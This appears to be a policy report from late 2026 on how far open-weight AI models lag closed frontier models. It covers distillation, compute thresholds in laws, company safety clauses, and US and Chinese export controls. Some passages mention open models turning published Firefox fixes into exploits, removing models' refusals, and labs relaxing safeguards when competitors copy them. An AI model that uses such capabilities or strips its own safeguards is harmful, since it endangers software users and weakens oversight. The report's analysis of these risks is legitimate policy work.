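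Mozilla's estimate from METR's data was 4.4 months, with the length of task that closed models complete half the time doubling every 5.5 months. If *L* is the lag and *d* the doubling time, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(*L* / *d*) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

A closed model that can manage 12-hour tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly could, would thus be ahead of an open model that can manage about seven-hour tasks. If closed models' task lengths doubled every four months instead, the same gap of 0.8 doublings would be a lag of 3.2 months. The lag can therefore be shorter because closed models are improving faster, even if open models are no closer to them in ability.

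Mozilla also estimated that open models' task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is doubtful because Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction and METR has tested few recent open models.

The UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026.

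*How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) gives the longest estimates, based on results from 17 benchmarks. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available.

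| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | An index of many tests | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index | 4 months on average |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
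| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tests, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress index, Ergo at release | 175 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test can greatly change the measured lag. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier in July 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that the same model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

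Ihle and colleagues suspect that open developers either fail to remove public test questions from their training data or deliberately train for the tests. This would explain why open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the private questions, so Ihle and colleagues think open models probably lag by more than 8 to 10 months on real work, though they call this speculation.

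The private figure may also be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which may have helped its models cross thresholds early. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result.

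Part of the difference comes from how each group counts. Raschka looks back only from a model's highest score. Ihle and colleagues count every threshold the model is the first open one to cross, including some that closed models crossed long before. Kimi K2.5, for example, crossed one threshold on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles about ten months after a closed model did, although it was less than ten months behind overall.

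The two groups of estimates also disagree about the trend. Mozilla's doubling times imply that open models are catching up, while Ihle and colleagues found that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and has grown since. A commenter on their analysis pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. METR measured its task length at 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. This one comparison suggests a lag nearly twice as long as Mozilla's estimate, but it used an older version of METR's method, and stronger open models have appeared since.

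A test that has become too easy gives little information about the lag between closed and open models. As the leading models approach full marks, their scores bunch together, and the test no longer measures further improvement in a closed model. On MMLU, one of the public benchmarks in the comparison, the best models are close to this point, and developers reported most of the scores for their own models.

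None of these methods counts the time a closed model spends inside its developer before release. Suppose a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it two months later. The measured lag is two months, but the laboratory had the capability for five months before anyone could download an equivalent. A developer that delays a release also shortens the measured lag, even if open models have made no progress.

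A government also cannot determine how long today's lead will last from past gaps, because those measurements cover only gaps that open models have already closed. The best closed models may have abilities that will take much longer to copy.

### When a similar score means similar work

Kimi K3's results varied widely between tests. According to Mozilla, it immediately ranked first in a blind vote on website code. Most of the figures below come from companies selling the models, so small differences mean little.

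| Test | Kimi K3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.8 (Sol, from OpenAI) |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 (Fable 5, from Anthropic) |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 92 rating points lower | Fable 5 |

If the last test uses the same scale as Chatbot Arena's ratings, a 92-point lead means Fable 5's work would win about 63% of comparisons, so K3 would still do better fairly often. But an employer who needs reliable work also has to know how bad the failures are and how easy they are to spot, which an average rating does not show.

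Customers may also get less from an open model than from an equally capable closed one. In a survey for Mozilla, developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap more to poor tools than to the models, and only 17% of respondents named inadequate performance as a major challenge. Criminals and hostile governments need not meet an ordinary company's standards for support, privacy or reliability, so slow commercial adoption does not mean misuse will also be slow.

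The same lag can matter more as models improve. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. The claim about R1 is too sweeping, since researchers had made good use of it to train other models. But K3 could do far more than R1, even though both were three to four months behind at release by Raschka's measure, so a government that tracked only the lag would miss how much more open models can now do.

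### AISLE and the flaws credited to Mythos

The security firm AISLE reported that small open models had found software flaws credited to Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. If this were true in general, closed models would have almost no lead in finding such flaws. But AISLE had shown the small models the relevant code.

This objection matters because recognising a flaw in a short passage is only part of finding one. In an invented example, a program has 20,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It would look excellent if tested only on the flawed function, but on the whole program it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, which someone would have to investigate to find the real flaw. An attacker would still have to turn that flaw into a working exploit.

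AISLE's claim is therefore evidence that small models can recognise some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but not that they can do its job unaided. The result still matters, because a good scaffold could divide a program into short passages, have a cheap model examine each one and use other software to check the flaws it reports. To settle the question, a tester would have to give both models the same complete programs and budget, then count the confirmed flaws and false alarms.

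Attackers sometimes have the relevant code as well. A published security fix shows which part of a program was faulty, so they have much less searching to do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release, and the victim would have needed to click only once.

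### Wider access and time to prepare

The researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that cheaper computing gives more people access to a given level of AI ability, while large developers stay ahead. Both can happen because everyone benefits from the lower cost. Suppose training a certain model costs $100 million and the cost then falls by 90%. A smaller company can now build it for $10 million, but a large developer that still spends $100 million can build a model that would previously have cost $1 billion.

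Recent history broadly fits this argument. Mozilla found that the price of using the cheapest model at GPT-4's level had fallen about 60-fold in 45 months. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. But closed developers still had the most capable models in December 2026.

Open weights and distillation spread access faster than falling training costs alone would, since neither requires users to train a model from scratch. An overseer also cannot assume that the company with the largest budget will always find a dangerous ability first. A smaller developer might concentrate on one field, or a user might discover something the original developer missed because its elicitation was weak.

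The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the lag gives society time to prepare, even if nobody can stop a new ability from spreading. People can see from a leading closed model which abilities will probably become widely available, and defenders can use the months before an open model matches it. They might fix vulnerable software, improve their monitoring or decide which systems to disconnect.

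The delay's usefulness depends on how quickly defenders can act. A company that needs two weeks to install a security update benefits a lot from four months' warning, but that is far too short for replacing equipment that lasts ten years. The delay also helps only if defenders know what the model can do. When a developer keeps both a model and its discoveries secret, it may have time to warn selected organisations, but others have no reason to start preparing. In the Firefox case, defenders could gain more by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it than by slowing the next open model.

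### The cryptography statement of 2 December 2026

An announcement by US security agencies provides an early test of both arguments. In a joint statement published by the NSA on 2 December, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography used to keep data secret and check who sent a message. The agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

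The agencies did not identify the companies, the models or the methods at risk. In separate guidance, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers. It also told them to remove several widely used methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the agency did not say anyone had broken or weakened them.

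A few days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical attacks on structured lattices, a family of mathematical problems underlying some post-quantum methods. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes the attack as requiring a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies were referring to this research. The NSA's guidance did not change the lattice-based standards.

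Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" but could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Cloudflare, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies supported the government's call to upgrade encryption systems. Their support suggests that they took the matter seriously, but it does not show what the undisclosed discoveries were.

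The case fits the view that large developers reach new abilities first. The companies that disclosed discoveries develop American frontier models, and Anthropic says it used unreleased Claude models for its lattice research. The agencies also expect such abilities to spread, and want to prepare for the "inevitable widespread use" of advanced AI, including by cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. This is a forecast about AI abilities in general. The agencies gave no date and did not say that any open-weight model could repeat the discoveries.

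The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. It is hard to judge from the published lags whether they do. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind when the news broke, but that figure measures general ability and excludes unreleased models. An open model that matches Claude Fable 5.1 on an index may still be far behind it in making discoveries in cryptography.

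Once someone publishes or steals a practical cryptographic attack, others can use it with ordinary software and don't need a comparable AI model. Other researchers can learn even from an announcement without details that a problem is worth working on, much as publicity about GPT-3 encouraged Google to build larger models. Defenders may therefore have less time than the lag between closed and open models suggests.

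The preparations take much longer than open models take to catch up. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys by 2030 and create digital signatures by 2031, with the full change due by 2035. Even if an open model took ten months to match the unreleased Claude models, it would arrive years before the first deadline. The warning is still useful for choosing which systems to upgrade first, isolating those that cannot be upgraded and temporarily strengthening others. The NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a possible stopgap.

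Even a long lag cannot protect information that adversaries have already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of decrypting it later. Stronger encryption can protect the owners' new messages, but not the copies already taken.

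## 2025 to 2026: how laws and company safety policies deal with copied models

A law on powerful AI models must define which models it covers, if possible before anyone uses them. Most such laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training, *C* in the formula *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Test scores would more closely reflect what worries lawmakers, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, and they vary with the software and prompts used, as LLaMA's conflicting MMLU scores showed.

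Distillation weakens the link between training compute and ability. Alibaba used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned this model on R1's answers, which added at most 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or less than 0.1 per cent. The resulting model scored nearly three times as high on AIME 2024 as the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The two models would be practically identical under a compute threshold.

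Chinese developers build leading open-weight models with far less computing than the American thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese models at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was thought to have reached 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. Yet by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind closed models when it was released. Efficient designs and better training methods probably explain much of this, and copying may explain some of the rest.

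### Europe counts synthetic data

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Chinese models exceed this threshold. The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The Act's recital 111, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles, lists what to count: pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The computing that produces a teacher's answers therefore counts towards the student's total, but it makes little difference. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens altogether. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the examples took about:

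2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations

Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for every one it kept, generating them all would have taken about 1/3,000 of the compute in the EU threshold. Most of the compute behind a teacher model's ability went into training it, which the recital does not mention. Someone who copies a closed model by collecting its answers usually doesn't know the model's size, so they could not calculate how much compute was used to generate those answers.

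The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering its test results, size and number of users. This lets regulators cover a strong distilled model, but only case by case, after someone has built it and perhaps published its weights.

The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model also loses the exemption if its licence limits commercial use or makes large users obtain separate permission. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires a separate agreement from larger companies that sell access to the model.

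Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴, some 2,700 times what DeepSeek's distillation run used. People who remove a model's refusals, or train it on a stronger model's answers, will nearly always stay below the threshold. This protects small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but a person who makes a model more dangerous may also have no duties under these rules.

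### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the definition does not mention distillation. The law's main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that distilled a frontier model into a smaller one could therefore fall below both thresholds and avoid these duties. A state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, so California could close this gap.

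New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also explicitly covered models distilled from these, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The $5 million threshold would have excluded nearly every distilled model made by academics, including Alpaca and s1. Because the definition described a larger model teaching a smaller one, a company that used a rival's model to improve an equally large model of its own might have argued that the clause did not apply.

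Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version takes effect in January 2027, so the distillation clause in the June 2025 version may not match what New York will regulate.

Congress may override both states' laws. A draft bill released in June 2026 would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It would instead impose federal duties on the largest developers, including outside audits twice a year.

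### A US rule that gave way to open models

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes two exemptions. The rule did not cover models whose weights were public, because the department judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

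Under the second exemption, the legal threshold would move whenever someone published a better model. On the index Raschka used, no closed model before Claude Fable 5.1 had scored as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the rule had been in force and the department had used that index, Moonshot, a Chinese company, would have exempted all those earlier closed models from American export controls by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

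Such a clause makes sense because stopping the export of a closed model achieves little when a better one is free to download. But the clause compares overall performance, so it would have exempted a closed model that trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index, even if that model was far ahead in biology or in finding software flaws.

The rule also gave countries a reason to publish model weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the weights of an advanced model trained on American-controlled chips would have fallen under US controls unless the developer made them public. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting that it had never enforced the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

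### When a competitor has no safeguards

Company safety policies contain similar clauses. Each company promises certain safeguards once its models reach dangerous levels of ability, but reserves the right to reconsider if others do not do the same.

| Policy | What it allows | Conditions or context |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer |
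| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | If another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent measures, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Google's own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Google presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry |

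An open copy could trigger OpenAI's clause if it reached High, the danger level the company had tested gpt-oss against. OpenAI could easily remain more protective than the other developer, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters or monitoring. It would also have to show that weaker safeguards would add little risk, which is harder. If OpenAI's own model were more capable than the copy, or easier for a novice to use, relaxing its safeguards could still add considerable risk.

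Anthropic's 2025 clause worked in much the same way, but the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under this approach, a copy that isn't dangerous could still affect Anthropic's decision if it is nearly as capable as Anthropic's own models. Google's wording is looser still, and the company could treat one developer's release of a model without safeguards as evidence that the industry had not adopted similar measures.

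All three clauses treat the competitor's model as something the company had no part in creating, but with distillation, the company's own product may have helped create it. A laboratory could release a model, fail to stop a rival from copying it, and then cite the copy as grounds for weaker safeguards on its next model. None of the clauses obliges a company to relax its safeguards, and public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders question the decision.

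### Washington's response, from April to December

The first federal bill on copying was H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill targets people who evade the owner's access controls and query a closed American model to replicate it or train a competing one. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* notes that the bill protects only closed models.

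According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, the networks that sell them false accounts and any governments that helped. It would report to Congress 30 days later, publish a list of attackers and update its findings for three years. Officials would also have to consider putting the offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. The president could choose to freeze their assets.

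The requirement to investigate may be the most useful part. Nearly all the public evidence about distillation comes from companies that compete with the accused. A government report could show how much a particular Chinese developer relied on American models, which neither those companies' reports nor tests of the finished models have established.

On 23 April, the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on the same subject signed by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In it, the administration promised to share intelligence with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on better defences and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. Kratsios admitted that models built through such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department told its diplomats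 to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw public access to both. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the decision to the models' hacking abilities. The legal publication Lawfare reports that these were the first export controls the United States had applied to an AI model. It also reports that the day after they were imposed, Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Lau and colleagues record a lawsuit and objections from legislators of both parties while the controls were in place. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

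AKE Group's *China* (2026) describes how Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July reopened a debate in Washington about whether the government should restrict open-weight models as it already restricts advanced chips. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies published a letter opposing a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed it days later. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the companies argued that every major laboratory uses distillation and that governments should deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

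The signatories had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Hugging Face distributes the models, and Meta and OpenAI have published weights themselves. But the distinction in the letter is still sound. A ban on open weights would also have covered models such as Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can inspect, but would have left a company free to distil Claude secretly for a closed product. CEPA adds that the companies rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material. That fits poorly with what happened two months later, when OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

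Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a harder line on 23 July, writing that when Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried Reuters' reporting, describes a meeting that month in Chengdu at which American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

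After Anthropic and OpenAI published their accusations in September, Congress also considered a milder approach. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in October, would have the government's standards institute define distillation attacks and develop voluntary methods to prevent them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

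The strongest measure so far limits access to computing power rather than copying itself. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 processors provide. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some data centres already serving such customers must obtain permission by 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

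H.R. 8283 had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. She argued that the bill would give American companies more time to develop their models safely. That benefit depends on companies using the time for safety, which the bill does not require.

### Beijing considers closing some releases

China's government long had good reasons to encourage open models. In March 2026, Luong wrote in *Two Loops* that the country had gone "all in" on them. Low prices and free weights had attracted users abroad, whose improvements helped the developers. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

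The policy came under strain as the models became more capable. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included a ban on public release. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source, but also called for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that these aims will become harder to reconcile. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Cheung and Wang saw a compromise emerging in August, under which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

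On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A developer would need a licence to export the weights or private technical details of a large model that met any one of three tests, by ChinaTalk's reading:

| Test | Models it would catch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 | Misses models trained efficiently or by distillation |
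| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | A developer can choose a smaller design |
| Among the world's ten best on a public ranking | Strong models of any size | The draft names no ranking, and rankings often disagree |

GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in late November, is an example of the second weakness. Z.AI claimed that the model, built on one with 750 billion parameters, performed as well as models three or four times the size. If that claim is true, the ranking test would catch it. That test is also the best of the three at catching distilled models, because it is based on results. However, the draft extends it to measures such as popularity and training efficiency, which are poor indicators of danger.

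*China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry said the proposal would not cover technology already in the public domain and that open-source projects would receive automatic licences once they registered. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft would ban exports of some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk warns that exempting public technology gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

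Exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, while Alibaba kept those of its latest flagship model private. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Five days later, it was still unclear which technologies the controls would cover and which activities companies had to register, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

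In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS called the draft a potential shift in China's support for open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads it as showing that Beijing can stop the releases, not that it has decided to. The October registrations support her reading so far.

Commercial pressure may also lead some Chinese developers to stop releasing their models openly. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites ChinaTalk's view that laboratories eventually won't be able to afford expensive training runs if they give the results away. A foreign company that relies on Chinese models can keep using the weights it has already downloaded, but its access to new ones depends on both government export policy and the developer's finances.

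### Sanctions, licences, American open models and better defences

Sanctions are meant to give developers a reason to stop distillation, which technical defences mostly don't. A developer that loses a few thousand false accounts can buy more, but it might give up distillation if it would otherwise lose access to American suppliers, banks and cloud services. CNAS proposes that the government first freeze the resellers' assets and bar American companies from serving the Chinese developers, and freeze the developers' own assets only if they continue. Stricter identity checks by cloud companies and routing services would make false accounts harder to get.

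The Entity List alone would not achieve this. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department does not treat answering a model query as an export, so a listed company might lawfully remain a customer. The department put Z.AI on the list in January 2025, and the company has since published some of the strongest open-weight models. An asset freeze would reach further, but it could also affect American businesses that have built products on Chinese weights. Once a copied ability appears in one public model, other developers can distil it from that model without using an American service. Just Security acknowledges that measures against named companies cannot easily reach this second round of copying.

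Licensing or delaying open releases lets a government act before the weights are public, the only time it has full control. Officials could test a model, warn the makers of vulnerable software and give them time to repair it, as Z.AI says it did before publishing GLM-5.3. The United States can license Amazon's weights and China can license Moonshot's, but neither has the jurisdiction to stop the other country's developers. The June controls showed how quickly a rival can take advantage. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would protect some companies from hidden flaws or censorship, but it would not stop a criminal who has a copy of the model.

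Others want the United States to publish more. Jamison argued in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026) that a country can strengthen its position by spreading its technology so widely that others depend on it. A second article in Just Security also argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has called for American distillation. American developers could do this more easily with the agreement of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors.

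American open models would give researchers and businesses an alternative to Chinese ones, and Amazon's Ergo shows that a large company is willing to supply one. They would address concerns about Chinese influence much better than concerns about misuse, because they would do nothing to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Chinese developers could download them too, and would no longer need false accounts to use a strong American model as a teacher for their own.

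Better defences help no matter who built the model an attacker uses. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. No licence or sanction will remove that model from the hackers' computers, but repaired software can make it less useful. Hospitals, utilities and small companies have to pay for the upgrades, though they had no say in the model's release, and some will take years to upgrade. Defences are also much weaker against some harms, such as fake sexual images, than against attacks on software. But improving defences is the only one of the four approaches that reduces the danger from models already in circulation, so governments need it whichever of the others they choose.

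### Can a slowdown hold?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that he agreed. Their companies could lose their lead by slowing down, depending on how fast others kept moving. Suppose the leaders are *L* months ahead and pause for *P* months, while their followers advance at a fraction *s* of the leaders' usual speed. At the end of the pause, the remaining lead is:

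*L* − *s* × *P*

If the leader is four months ahead and pauses for six months, followers working at full speed will be two months ahead when the pause ends. At half speed, they will still be a month behind.

The value of *s* depends partly on copying. A developer that relies on American models as teacher models will slow down when no better ones appear, but one with its own methods and enough chips can continue. If the leading developers keep training models but stop releasing them, they can deprive copiers of new teachers without losing their lead. However, the frontier would not slow down, and outsiders would know less about it.

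*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) suggests that policy can reduce *s*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI missed its November release date for its flagship GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Another source said that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Both sources were anonymous, and Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains. But if the account of Z.AI is right, it is some of the clearest evidence yet that copying mattered to a Chinese flagship model.

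Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would soon slow the smaller updates between flagship models, while limits on computing power would hurt the long pretraining runs that flagship models need. The computing limits may lose their effect if Chinese chips can sustain such runs, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether they can.

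Amodei wants to deal with the problem of competitors in steps. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, which does little to reduce its lead. It has also called for chip controls and action against distillation, which would hold followers back while the leaders slowed down.

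OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators and has called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported. National rules would stop one American company from gaining by ignoring a slowdown that the others followed, but they would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba. OpenAI's two-week pause in some training, announced in August, was too short to test whether a company can slow down and keep its lead.

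A longer slowdown would therefore need China's agreement. The October draft offers some hope of this, since Beijing now also considers certain models too dangerous to export freely, partly because it wants to keep AI under human control. The two governments would still have to decide which training runs to limit. If they chose 10²⁶ operations, the figure in both California's law and China's draft, American laboratories would have to stop at a level that no Chinese model had reached by October 2026. Chinese developers could still train models using five times as much computing as their largest so far, and distill American models into them.
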